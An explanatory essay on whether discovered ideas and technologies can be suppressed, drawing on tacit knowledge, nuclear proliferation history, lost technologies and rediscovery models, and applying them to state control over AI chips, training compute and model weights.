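# Whether discovered ideas and technologies can be suppressed, and state control over the spread of AI

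## What does it mean to suppress an idea or a technology?

To suppress an idea or a technology is to act so that fewer people know of it, can use it or do use it than otherwise would. States, churches, guilds and companies have tried to do this through censorship, secrecy, bans, licensing and control over materials. A common objection is that nobody can destroy an idea once someone has discovered it, so no authority can stop the technology from spreading. People now raise this objection about artificial intelligence (AI), while governments act as though it were wrong. Since 2022, United States export controls have required sellers to get government permission before shipping advanced AI chips to China.

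An idea can survive even when people can't act on it, as the example of bread shows. The objection depends on inferring the ability to act on an idea from the idea's survival.

### Idea, instructions, skill and capability

Someone who has only heard that dough can rise and bake into a loaf has the *idea*, the knowledge that the thing is possible. A recipe, with its quantities, times and temperatures, is *explicit knowledge*. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), defines this as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and pass on without meeting. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, such as a baker's feel for when dough has been kneaded enough. *Capability* is being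 able to make the loaf, which takes the recipe, the baker, flour, yeast, an oven and fuel. If the flour runs out, the baker can't make bread, even though all the knowledge remains.

Knowing that a technology is possible is useful to someone trying to build it, even without the details. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, did not know whether their design would work. Everyone who has tried since has known that a bomb is possible, as Dennis (2013) points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats ideas and details as separate dangers for the same reason. *What are information hazards* summarises his distinction between an "idea hazard", a general idea that creates risk even without a specification, and a "data hazard", which is something specific, like the genetic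 sequence of a lethal pathogen. Censoring a blueprint after the technology has been announced therefore suppresses the data but not the idea.

Tacit knowledge is harder to see, because people notice it mostly when it is missing. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, describes in Physics Today's *Q&A* what happened when laboratories tried to copy a new laser. The journals had published very good instructions, but those who worked only from the articles built something that looked like a laser and would not lase. Those who had only a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long and its inductance (its resistance to rapid changes in current) too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

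Once Collins has explained the missing detail, though, it fits into a sentence, so it may have been merely unwritten rather than tacit. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the concept of tacit knowledge, held that "we can know more than we can tell", and that an apprentice picks up the rules of a craft by watching the master without either of them noticing. *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* questions this, since somebody could surely describe, draw or mime the master's gestures. The distinction matters for suppression because merely unwritten skill protects a secret only until someone writes a better manual, while skill that nobody can write down protects it for as long as the people who have it don't move away or teach anyone.

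Even then, the protection usually amounts to delay. Carrigan recounts that Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building uranium centrifuges, but many of their machines still destroyed themselves. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said on television that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor spinning 60,000 to 80,000 times a minute. The engineers worked this out for themselves, after losing some centrifuges and, Carrigan reckons, probably weeks of work. Dennis argues more generally that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but will probably make it fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

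The barrier can also weaken as makers build skill into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine for it. The management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi claimed in 1995 that a home bread machine and its manual had captured a master baker's tacit knowledge. Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested this claim in *The bread-making machine* by baking with and without one. They concluded that the machine mimics only a few of the baker's actions, and that it works because the people around it supply the rest. They may well be right about what knowledge is, but a household no longer needs a baker to make a loaf, so anyone who relied on the scarcity of bakers has lost that protection.

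### What can come of an attempt

An attempt at suppression can end in six different ways, and people use the one word for all of them.

| Outcome | What it would mean for bread | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery prevented | Nobody ever learns that dough can rise | Nothing, since nothing came into being |
| Discovery delayed | People learn it a century later than they would have | Everything, from the later date |
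| Knowledge kept secret | One guild bakes; outsiders see the loaves and cannot learn the method | The know-how inside the guild, the bare idea outside |
| Use restricted to some | Everyone has the recipe, but only licensed bakers may own an oven | The recipe everywhere, the capability among the licensed |
| Use given up | Bakers know how and stop | The idea and the recipe, and the skill while the bakers live |
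| Ability lost | Nobody alive can bake without working it out afresh | Perhaps the idea, perhaps a recipe |

Historians cannot list ideas that nobody had, so they cannot count the cases where prevention worked. They also under-count secrets that were kept, because they never learn of some of them. The historical record will therefore always make discoveries seem more likely to get out than they are.

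People can give up a technology without forgetting it. *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, describes the physicist Edward Teller's plan to dig seaports by melting Arctic ice with hydrogen bombs, which anyone can still look up. That plan was easy to give up because it had so little to recommend it. A technology that its owners still find useful is much harder to abandon. Skills can also be lost over time if nobody uses them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, later builders would have to reinvent much of the craft. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the argument from skill to the whole network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions that sustains these weapons, and asks how states could dismantle it.

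When a ban delays a technology without preventing it, whether the ban succeeded depends on its aim. Suppose a kingdom forbids the sale of ovens to its neighbour, and the neighbour bakes its first loaf ten years later. One historian writes that the ban failed because the neighbour has bread, while another writes that the ban delayed it by ten years. The ban failed if the king wanted his neighbour never to bake, but it fully succeeded if he wanted an advantage during a three-year war.

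The second historian has probably overstated the gain as well. The delay a control causes is the date at which the other side succeeded minus the date at which it would have succeeded anyway. If the neighbour had no oven-makers and would have needed six years in any case, the ban added only four. Only the first date is ever on record. The second has to be estimated, so supporters and opponents of a policy can each choose the estimate that suits them. Judging whether a control succeeded requires a stated aim, a stated period and an honest estimate of what would have happened without it. The value of the delay also depends on how people used the time. Dennis counts delay as valuable because it gives analysts and policymakers room to think and act, and a government that does neither has gained little.

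### What AI consists of

"AI" in these arguments usually means general-purpose systems such as chatbots and coding assistants. Almost a billion people use such systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), so nobody could now suppress the idea itself. But the capability depends on several parts that different people hold, and a state may be able to withhold some of them and not others.

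Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs made of layers of connected nodes that pass numbers to one another. A *weight* is the strength of one connection. In *training*, a developer feeds the network an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). *Inference* is running the finished model, which uses its weights to turn a question into an answer.

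Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second, which chip makers advertise, measures speed. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest runs probably passed ten times that figure in 2025, as reported in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

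A developer who wants to build a leading model from scratch needs all of the following:

- **Published methods.** The transformer, the network design behind most leading models, has been in the open literature since 2017. This is explicit knowledge, and anyone can read it.
- **Unpublished methods.** Companies keep much of what they know about building their best models to themselves, partly as trade secrets. Some of it sits in documents and code, and some only in the heads of staff.
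- **Data.** Developers collect text, images and other examples from across the internet, then filter and clean them, which takes a good deal of labour.
- **Skilled people.** They carry the tacit knowledge. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks that relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier at present.
- **Chips.** A small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide their equipment. An input like this, which few control and everyone needs, is a *chokepoint*.

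Training turns all this into weights, which don't fit neatly into the categories that worked for bread. Weights are a file that people can copy as easily as a recipe. Barnett puts the weights of the top openly available models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. But nobody can learn how to build the model by reading its weights. They are more like the bread machine than the recipe, because anyone with the file and enough chips can use the model without the skill that went into making it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A model released this way is called an *open-weight model*, but it is not necessarily open source, since the developer may still withhold the training data and code.

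Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on a single cluster of only a few. This difference is central to the case for acting before anyone trains a dangerous model. To control training, a state has to watch a limited number of very large installations. Once a model's weights have got out, controlling its use means watching clusters perhaps a thousandth of the size, wherever they are, and Barnett doubts that a state could even verify the deletion of every copy.

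A few GPUs can run one copy of a model for a modest number of users, but a company that serves millions needs data centres for inference too. Newer "reasoning" systems also improve their answers by working through intermediate steps, which uses more chips at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the existing legal thresholds count training compute but not inference compute, so a developer could add capability by running a model for longer without increasing the compute that counts. Barnett acknowledges that future methods may blur the line between training and inference. However, inference is also getting cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. It also points out that organisations without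 GPUs can download smaller open-weight models and run them on conventional servers. These models are weaker than the frontier models in Barnett's comparison but good enough for many purposes.

### Six questions to put to a case

Silk, poison gas and computer chips have little in common as objects. The same questions apply to an attempt to control any of them.

1. *How many independent parties held the knowledge?* A single guild can keep quiet. If a dozen groups reached the method separately, all of them must, and one talkative member undoes the rest. When Bengio and colleagues give examples of current language systems, they name twelve, each from a different developer.

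2. *Did the capability need a scarce material?* Flour is everywhere and enriched uranium is not. Where a material or a machine comes from only a few places, a state can control that and leave the knowledge alone.

3. *How much of the knowledge was tacit?* The answer has a date attached, since it changes once somebody writes the better manual or sells the machine.

4. *Could anyone detect use?* A hundred thousand chips in one place draw attention in a way that a few in a back room do not. A ban on something invisible depends on the goodwill of those whom it binds.

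5. *How strong was the incentive to defect?* People give up a useless technology readily. Barnett expects strong incentives to develop a highly capable AI model despite the risks, and perhaps the strongest for one that can automate AI research, because the danger from automating research may be less apparent than the danger from a model that could do harm directly.

6. *How long did control last?* The count should run from the start of the control to the first party that got around it, and the answer means something only beside the period that the controllers had in mind.

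## Why might a discovered idea be impossible to destroy?

Written out premise by premise, the argument is better than the slogan.

1. People can copy an idea at almost no cost, and whoever passes it on still has it.
2. Anyone who sets out to destroy every copy has no way of knowing which copy is the last.
3. What one person has found, another can find.
4. The most useful clue to making something work is the knowledge that it works, and one public success gives everybody that clue.
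5. A ban favours whoever breaks it while the others comply, so sooner or later somebody will break it.

Anyone who accepts all five premises has good reason to think that no authority can destroy a discovered idea. Many people then conclude, without adding another premise, that no authority can stop the technology either.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a case in which all the premises hold. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in September 1933. Bostrom supposes that he had also realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would want his colleagues to stop publishing, but few would listen if he kept his reasons to himself, and explaining them would spread the secret. If the government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would try to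 guess what the danger was, and some would succeed. An opponent of the ban might publish the answer, spies would carry it abroad, and foreign physicists would find it on their own. Bostrom writes that "we cannot un-invent," and he doubts that even the collapse of civilisation would help. The survivors would remember what had caused it, and if their descendants forgot, they would rediscover it once they returned to nuclear physics.

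### Hidden copies and burned libraries

A well-known statement of the argument comes from *The Physicists*, a play by the Swiss playwright Friedrich Dürrenmatt. Möbius, a physicist, has made discoveries so dangerous that he pretends to be mad and hides in an asylum. Two fellow patients turn out to be spies from rival powers who want his work. Möbius burns his notes and persuades both men to stay locked up with him. But the asylum's director had already copied the notes and has founded factories to exploit them. Möbius concludes, "What was once thought can never be unthought," in the English version quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Physicists at Fifty* (2012).

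The web page *Friedrich Dürrenmatt* opens with the German line, "Was einmal gedacht wurde, kann nicht mehr zurückgenommen werden". Literally, this means that what someone has once thought can no longer be taken back. Möbius is answering his own earlier statement to the spies that physicists had to take back their knowledge and that he had done so. The literal version is the more careful claim, because an idea that its inventor cannot take back from other people may still be lost when those people die.

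The plot supports the premise about the last copy, because Möbius has no way of knowing that von Zahnd has copied his papers. It gives less support to the conclusion, because he fails only when a particular person gets to the papers in time, and she becomes dangerous because she has factories as well as notes. Dürrenmatt drew a different moral. In the points he appended to the play, he wrote that what concerns everyone can only be resolved by everyone, and that an individual who tries to resolve it alone is bound to fail. That counts against one man suppressing a discovery in secret, but leaves open whether people could do so together. The New Atlantis objects that open publication would also have given von Zahnd the discoveries.

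In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968, reprinted in *Objective Knowledge*, 1972), the philosopher Karl Popper imagines two catastrophes. In the first, humanity loses all its machines and tools, and everything anyone has learned about how to use them, but the libraries survive and people can still learn from books. Popper thinks that "after much suffering, our world may get going again". In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and he expects civilisation not to re-emerge for many millennia.

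If the libraries survive, written ideas let people regain a capability that everyone has lost, much as the argument requires. But Popper is probably too optimistic about the books, since he has also removed the tacit knowledge that they leave out. His case in which the libraries burn is a problem for the claim that ideas are indestructible, because he assumes that people who lose both the copies and the memories can lose their ideas for thousands of years.

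### Ideas as abstract objects

Popper meant his imagined catastrophes to show that theories exist partly independently of anybody's mind. He distinguished a world of physical things, a world of mental states, and a "third world" of the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. TheCollector's *What Are Karl Popper's Three Worlds?* explains the difference with Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which exists in printed scores, in performances and in people's memories. The symphony survives if someone burns a score, because the score is only one embodiment of it.

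Someone might go further and argue that an idea is an abstract object, like the number seven. On this view, nobody can destroy the design of a bomb, just as nobody can destroy a number.

If ideas are timeless, the design of the atomic bomb already existed in 1300. It harmed nobody then because no one had thought of it, written it down or built it. Timeless ideas are as indestructible before discovery as after it, so their indestructibility cannot explain why discovery should make control hopeless. Censors and licensing officers deal with the documents, people, machines and materials that embody ideas, and they can succeed or fail at that whether or not ideas are timeless.

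Popper's position was less extreme. He compared the third world to a spider's web, which an animal produces, and said that his theory differed radically from Plato's theory of eternal forms. He also held that a book contains knowledge even if nobody ever reads it, provided that somebody could understand it, but this still requires a book to exist. In his 1978 lecture on the three worlds, Popper placed human suffering in the world of mental states and called avoidable suffering the central moral problem. The harms that a government hopes to prevent occur in the mental and physical worlds, and it can try to prevent them without altering the third world.

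### Finding an idea again

If an idea can vanish along with its copies, the argument depends heavily on rediscovery. John Stuart Mill thought that rediscovery was the only advantage truth had. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he calls the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods", and argues that persecution works unless the heretics are already too strong. He writes that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities put it down each time. His examples include Arnold of Brescia, Savonarola, the Lollards and the Hussites. Even after Luther, persistent persecutors rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire. Mill believes that the Romans could have eliminated Christianity too, and that it spread because their persecutions were short and far apart.

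Mill then concedes that although people may extinguish a true opinion many times, others will generally rediscover it over the ages, until it reappears at a time when it can escape persecution and grow strong enough to resist. Luther's story fits this fairly well. After reading the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus in 1520, he wrote that he had been teaching Hus's doctrines without knowing it. But Hus had died at the stake in 1415, so his persecutors had delayed this rediscovery by about a century.

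Mill overstates his case in places. He lists the Vaudois, or Waldensians, among those put down, but they still have churches in Italy. Most of his examples also concern movements that lost their followers while records of their beliefs survived, so he and the defenders of indestructibility are partly talking about different things. Religious opinions may also be a poor guide to technology, because a church needs many believers, whereas a few people can build and use a weapon. And an experiment gives the same result to anyone who repeats it, so people would probably rediscover a scientific fact sooner than a doctrine.

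A suppressed idea may be discovered again, since there is evidence that different people often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries credited to one person would otherwise have been made by others too. Scientists usually drop their work when they learn that somebody else has published, so historians have no second discovery to find. Secrecy hides other cases, such as public-key cryptography, which the British government discovered first but did not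 announce.

Such lists have a selection problem because their compilers looked for discoveries made more than once. Without a count of the discoveries made only once, 148 cases do not show how common repeated discovery is. Merton's reply about abandoned work is plausible but makes his thesis hard to refute, because he can count a discovery made twice as support and treat a discovery made once as one that would have been made twice.

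What looks like one discovery made by several people may also be several different discoveries. In a 1959 essay, the historian Thomas Kuhn examined twelve scientists associated with the discovery of energy conservation and found that no two of them had said the same thing. This is a serious objection when the question is whether science follows a fixed path. But it should not reassure a censor much, because a rival can still get the same result by a different method.

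Not every idea has several people working on it. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg accepts that independent inventors sometimes reach the same idea at about the same time, because the preconditions are in place and many people are interested. But he adds that technologies often spend a long time as "sleeping beauties", which people know about but nobody has yet invested in. His example is the semaphore, a system of visual signals for sending messages over long distances.

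### How long rediscovery might take

This simple model is only an illustration of the delays involved. Suppose that *n* groups are looking for an idea separately, and each finds it at a rate of *r* a year, so that *r* = 0.05 means roughly a 5% chance in any one year. Their combined rate is *nr*, so the average wait is 1/(*nr*) years. The chance that nobody has found the idea after *t* years is exp(−*nrt*), where exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*.

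| Groups searching | Rate for each group, per year | Chance that the idea is still unfound after 10 years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 61% | 20 years |
| 5 | 0.05 | 8% | 4 years |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.7% | 2 years |
| 10, if news of a success doubles the rate | 0.10 | less than 0.01% | 1 year |

As long as one group keeps searching at a steady rate, the chance that nobody finds the idea falls towards zero, so the premise about rediscovery is right in the very long run. But a censor who persuaded nine out of ten groups to stop would raise the average wait from two years to twenty, which is a large gain for a policy the slogan implies is futile.

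The model probably overstates the chance of rediscovery. Real groups read the same journals and wait for the same instruments, so all ten may be held up by the same missing part. Nobody knows *r* in advance, either. Suppose the idea is equally likely to be easy, with *r* = 0.095, or hard, with *r* = 0.005. The average rate is still 0.05, but the chance that all ten groups miss the idea for ten years rises from 0.7% to 30%, because they may well all miss it if it is hard.

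But *r* is unlikely to stay constant. It rises as science advances, and it can jump when somebody announces a success. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States had used two. Spies sped up the Soviet work, but Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, reports that it would have taken only another year or two without them. Even perfect secrecy would have done little to delay a large state programme that had a strong motive and knew a bomb was possible.

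### From surviving ideas to working technology

Nothing so far establishes that a *capability* will survive or come back. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) proposes a principle that would fill this gap, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, researchers may reach it by an indirect one, or general progress in instruments and understanding may eventually make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

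Bostrom presents this as a conjecture and gives two ways it could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop even with unlimited time, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. He also warns that having a capability does not imply using it. Sandberg points out that the conjecture can't be strictly true, since the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts and nobody will ever build most of them. But he thinks the important question is whether an advanced civilisation could get any significant capability it wanted. If so, some of those capabilities could end the world, and he takes this as a reason to try to prevent the conjecture from coming true.

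Even if the conjecture is right, it gives no timeline for turning an idea into a working technology. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but according to Sandberg, most of it was not built until 1991. Sandberg adds that craftsmen of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts precisely enough. The idea was public and never banned, yet it produced no machine for well over 150 years.

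The conjecture doesn't imply that a capability will reach everyone, either. The real atomic bomb differs from Bostrom's imaginary one mainly in needing several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Seventy-three years after Hiroshima, Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons and no non-state group believed ever to have had one. He partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts. Sandberg likewise concludes that keeping the general secrets proved impossible, but restricting materials, processes and key components proved feasible. The idea can't be taken back in either case, but the outcomes differ because the imaginary bomb uses materials people can find anywhere, such as glass and batteries.

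The premise that rivals gain by breaking a ban comes closest to supporting the conclusion about technology, because it concerns what people will do. But the gain varies from case to case, and a rival who wants to break the ban may lack the means.

### Is technological development inevitable?

Some people hold the stronger view that technology follows its own path and society can only adapt to it, a form of *technological determinism*. Brian Martin, who writes on science, technology and society, collected examples of this view from the 1960s and 1970s. In a 1977 letter to a university gazette, one writer declared that nobody had ever succeeded in stopping "the development of a proven scientific advance". Edward Teller wrote in 1970 that progress "cannot be and will not be stopped". He also wrote that Plowshare, the American programme for digging canals and producing gas with nuclear explosives,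 would go ahead, but the United States closed it in 1977. Based on a survey of past prohibitions, the writer Kevin Kelly holds the milder view that bans postpone technologies rather than end them.

Martin replies that any piece of knowledge has many possible applications and that societies take up only a few. Selective breeding works on animals, but hardly anyone has applied it to people, despite the efforts of eugenicists. Plant breeders produced tomatoes hard enough to survive mechanical pickers but made virtually no effort to produce more nutritious ones. He compares technology to a vehicle that could go to many destinations, whereas determinists see a train that can only speed up or stop. He also notes that people who call technology unstoppable are nearly always defending something that governments and large businesses want and citizens' groups oppose.

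Martin's examples show that people can decline to apply an idea, but the knowledge remains, and a later generation could decide to use it. Martin considers this objection and calls it academic, because those who talk of unstoppable science are usually defending a particular use of it. Their claim may still be true even if it serves their interests. Martin's reply is a fair answer to Teller but a weaker one to Bostrom, who distinguishes obtaining a capability from using it and worries about technologies that would let a single user cause a catastrophe.

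Martin ends by asking why anyone would warn citizens that their opposition was futile if the technology really were unstoppable. One answer is that opponents can delay a technology for years even if they can't prevent it, and its supporters want it sooner. But a determinist who gives that answer has accepted that delay is possible. Bostrom argues that delay can matter even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, because protective technologies ought to arrive before the dangers they protect against. Sandberg's example is vaccination, which he sees no strong reason to think had to come after long sea voyages. He thinks that if it had come first, it would have prevented the massive pandemics in the New World.

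## Can people lose the ability to make something they once made?

People have sometimes had a working technology and then lost the ability to make it. Around the year 672, an architect named Callinicus gave the Byzantine Empire Greek fire, an incendiary that burned on water, which its navy used against enemy ships. *We rarely lose technology*, a survey of supposedly lost inventions, recounts that the Arabs and the Bulgars captured some of the fireships but still could not copy the weapon. The Byzantines had split up the work of making and operating it so that nobody knew the whole system. Greek fire disappears from accounts of battles in the early 1200s, possibly because the shrinking empire could no longer organise such a complicated effort. Modern researchers have several theories about the mixture, but they will probably never know which is right.

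The Byzantines used Greek fire to set ships on fire from a distance. The recipe is lost, but later navies found other ways to do that. *Technically Lost*, another survey, therefore classes Greek fire as an "obsolete enigma", a technology whose workings remain unknown but which other inventions have since equalled. Forgetting how to make a dangerous technology prevents harm only if nobody has another way to do the same thing.

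### How often technologies disappear

*Technically Lost* examines proposed counterexamples to Kevin Kelly's claim, made on American radio in 2011, that no kind of technology has ever died out worldwide. Most of them fail. Some never existed as described, like Archimedes' heat ray. Engineers could rebuild others whenever they wanted, like Roman artillery. Many more vanished but were later rediscovered. The final list of technologies that people lost and have neither recovered nor equalled has one entry, the Electronium, an early electronic machine that composed music. Elsewhere the survey also counts the method for petrifying corpses used by Girolamo Segato, a nineteenth-century Egyptologist who destroyed his notes shortly before he died. *We rarely lose technology* reaches much the same conclusion, on the grounds that people usually document what is important to them, and if they don't, somebody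 can often reverse-engineer a surviving example.

Both surveys can cover only technologies known to have existed. Between the ninth and fourteenth centuries, printers in the Middle East ran a sophisticated industry using cast tin plates, and later generations forgot it so completely that historians only recently learned of it. Nobody knows how many other trades disappeared without a trace. Whether modern makers have "equalled" an old technique is also a matter of judgement. *Technically Lost* says smiths still cannot reliably reproduce Damascus steel, while *We rarely lose technology* says they can make metal with the same pattern and sharpness.

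Losing knowledge can also do a lot of harm before anyone recovers it. By 1799 the Royal Navy routinely gave its sailors lemon juice against scurvy, half a century after the discovery that it worked. In 1860 the navy switched to a substitute that did not work, and it rediscovered the cure only in the early 1900s, too late to help the sailors who had fallen ill in the meantime.

### Why a small population might lose a skill

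A skill can fade even when nobody suppresses it and no disaster kills the people who have it. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model of how this could happen. In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most end up less skilled than that person, but occasionally one becomes more skilled.

The outcome depends on three numbers. The most common result falls short of the master's skill by an amount *a*. The number *b* measures how widely the results vary, and *N* is the number of people. Henrich assumes a particular curve for the results (a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell with a longer tail on the upper side). With that curve, the best of *N* people is on average *b* ln *N* more skilled than the average person, where ln is the natural logarithm, so a larger population has a better master to copy. The average pupil does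 slightly better than the most common result, by 0.577*b*, because a few pupils do unusually well. Adding these up gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

change in average skill = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill holds steady when *N* = exp(*a*/*b* − 0.577), and it declines in any smaller population.

| How hard the skill is to copy (*a*/*b*) | Population needed to keep it |
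|---|---|
| 5 | about 83 |
| 7 | about 620 |
| 9 | about 4,600 |

The number of people needed to sustain a skill rises steeply with its difficulty, so a population that shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours may keep making simple things while it loses the ability to make difficult ones. The decline is gradual and can happen even when each generation does its best to learn.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago or somewhat earlier. Archaeologists find bone tools and fish bones at older Tasmanian sites, but not at sites less than about 3,500 years old. When Europeans arrived, the islanders numbered perhaps a few thousand and used a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Henrich argues that so few people could not sustain skills that a larger, connected population had built up.

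Many archaeologists dispute the claim that the Tasmanians lost technologies because their population was small. Some argue that they stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more food for the effort, in which case they abandoned the technology rather than lost it. The old story that they had forgotten how to make fire is probably false. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend on their environment and their risk of going hungry. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues questioned the assumption that pupils copy the best master, and noted that comparisons among hunter-gatherer societies generally find no link between population and the complexity of tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had found such a link among Pacific islands in 2010, so the question remains open.

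Henrich's model therefore explains how skills could fade more convincingly than it explains what happened in Tasmania. It also leaves out writing, which lets people learn from experts who died long ago, so the skills most at risk in a literate society are those that nobody has managed to write down.

### The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

A country of hundreds of millions may depend on a few dozen people for a skill. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this point about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good weapons designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty. Another put the number at about seventy, split between Los Alamos and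 Livermore.

These designers worked with computer programs of up to a million lines that simulate an explosion. The physics behind the programs is well established, but the programs leave some of it out and approximate the rest. One designer estimated that they explained 95% of the physical phenomena at best and sometimes only half. When the laboratories tested a weapon, designers thought a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the energy released. The tests could not always show which model was right, because they gave mainly overall results, and several different models might fit the same result.

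Designers therefore had to judge which calculations to trust. They learned to do this over years of comparing predictions with tests and having senior colleagues criticise their proposals. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One designer tried to write a classified textbook containing all this knowledge, but gave up because it was "too dynamic". Manufacturing also relied on judgement. For each weapon system, designers at Livermore answered 150 to 200 queries a month about parts with slight nicks and scratches, and had to judge which flaws mattered. The written specifications never covered everything, so production workers learned to fill the gaps.

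MacKenzie and Spinardi think this judgement might disappear if the work stopped for about two generations. Later builders would still have the documents and perhaps some old weapons, but MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason in principle why working out the rest should be easier the second time. They compare this relearning to that of modern archaeologists, who have taught themselves to make flint tools but can't be sure they use the same technique as people in the Stone Age.

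MacKenzie and Spinardi claim only that nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". The main qualification is that people would still know that such weapons work. They would also know which broad approaches had succeeded, so they could avoid some false starts. Engineers in the civil nuclear industry would have kept up some of the relevant skills.

The designers had a reason to emphasise their own judgement. Livermore was resisting pressure for a ban on nuclear tests, and argued that nobody could be sure of ageing weapons without testing them. But even Ray Kidder, the laboratory's one public dissenter, told Congress that experienced designers could keep the stockpile reliable by using their judgement and remanufacturing weapons, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*. The laboratories'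 computer specialists might have liked to claim that their programs were enough, but they did not tell MacKenzie and Spinardi that. The interviewees' self-interest is therefore more reason to doubt their views on testing than to doubt that the skill exists.

Weapons designers lost one part of their training when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, but their work continued. Hugh Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who had spent time among the designers at Livermore, describes those who stayed on as trying to train a new generation to maintain weapons it could not test. Even replacing the epoxy in an old weapon could make a design team afraid that the weapon might no longer work. The designers still ran simulations and studied data from tests of the 1950s and 1960s, so the interruption was much smaller than the one MacKenzie and Spinardi have in mind.

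### Copying the first atomic bomb

If written instructions were enough, a country that had them should have been able to build a nuclear bomb much faster than the Americans did. MacKenzie and Spinardi collected approximate dates for each national programme.

| Country | Work began | First test | Years taken | Began by copying an earlier bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
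| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Apparently not |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Apparently not |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Not known |

The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and spy who had helped to design it. Yuli Khariton, the head of the project, asked for 70 people, and officials wondered why he needed so many. He ended up with many times that number, and later said that his staff had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Britain had a further advantage because several of its scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laborious work done there. The original plan for Britain's atomic research establishment called for fewer than 400 staff, but by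 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. The British also had to change the design, so the bomb they tested was no longer a copy of the American one.

Later programmes had similar trouble. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a detailed design, but the Pakistanis needed several years to master part of it. One official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought computers, programs and specialised equipment from abroad, but it still had no bomb after about fifteen years, when the Gulf War ended its programme in 1991. According to the paper, the programme's greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

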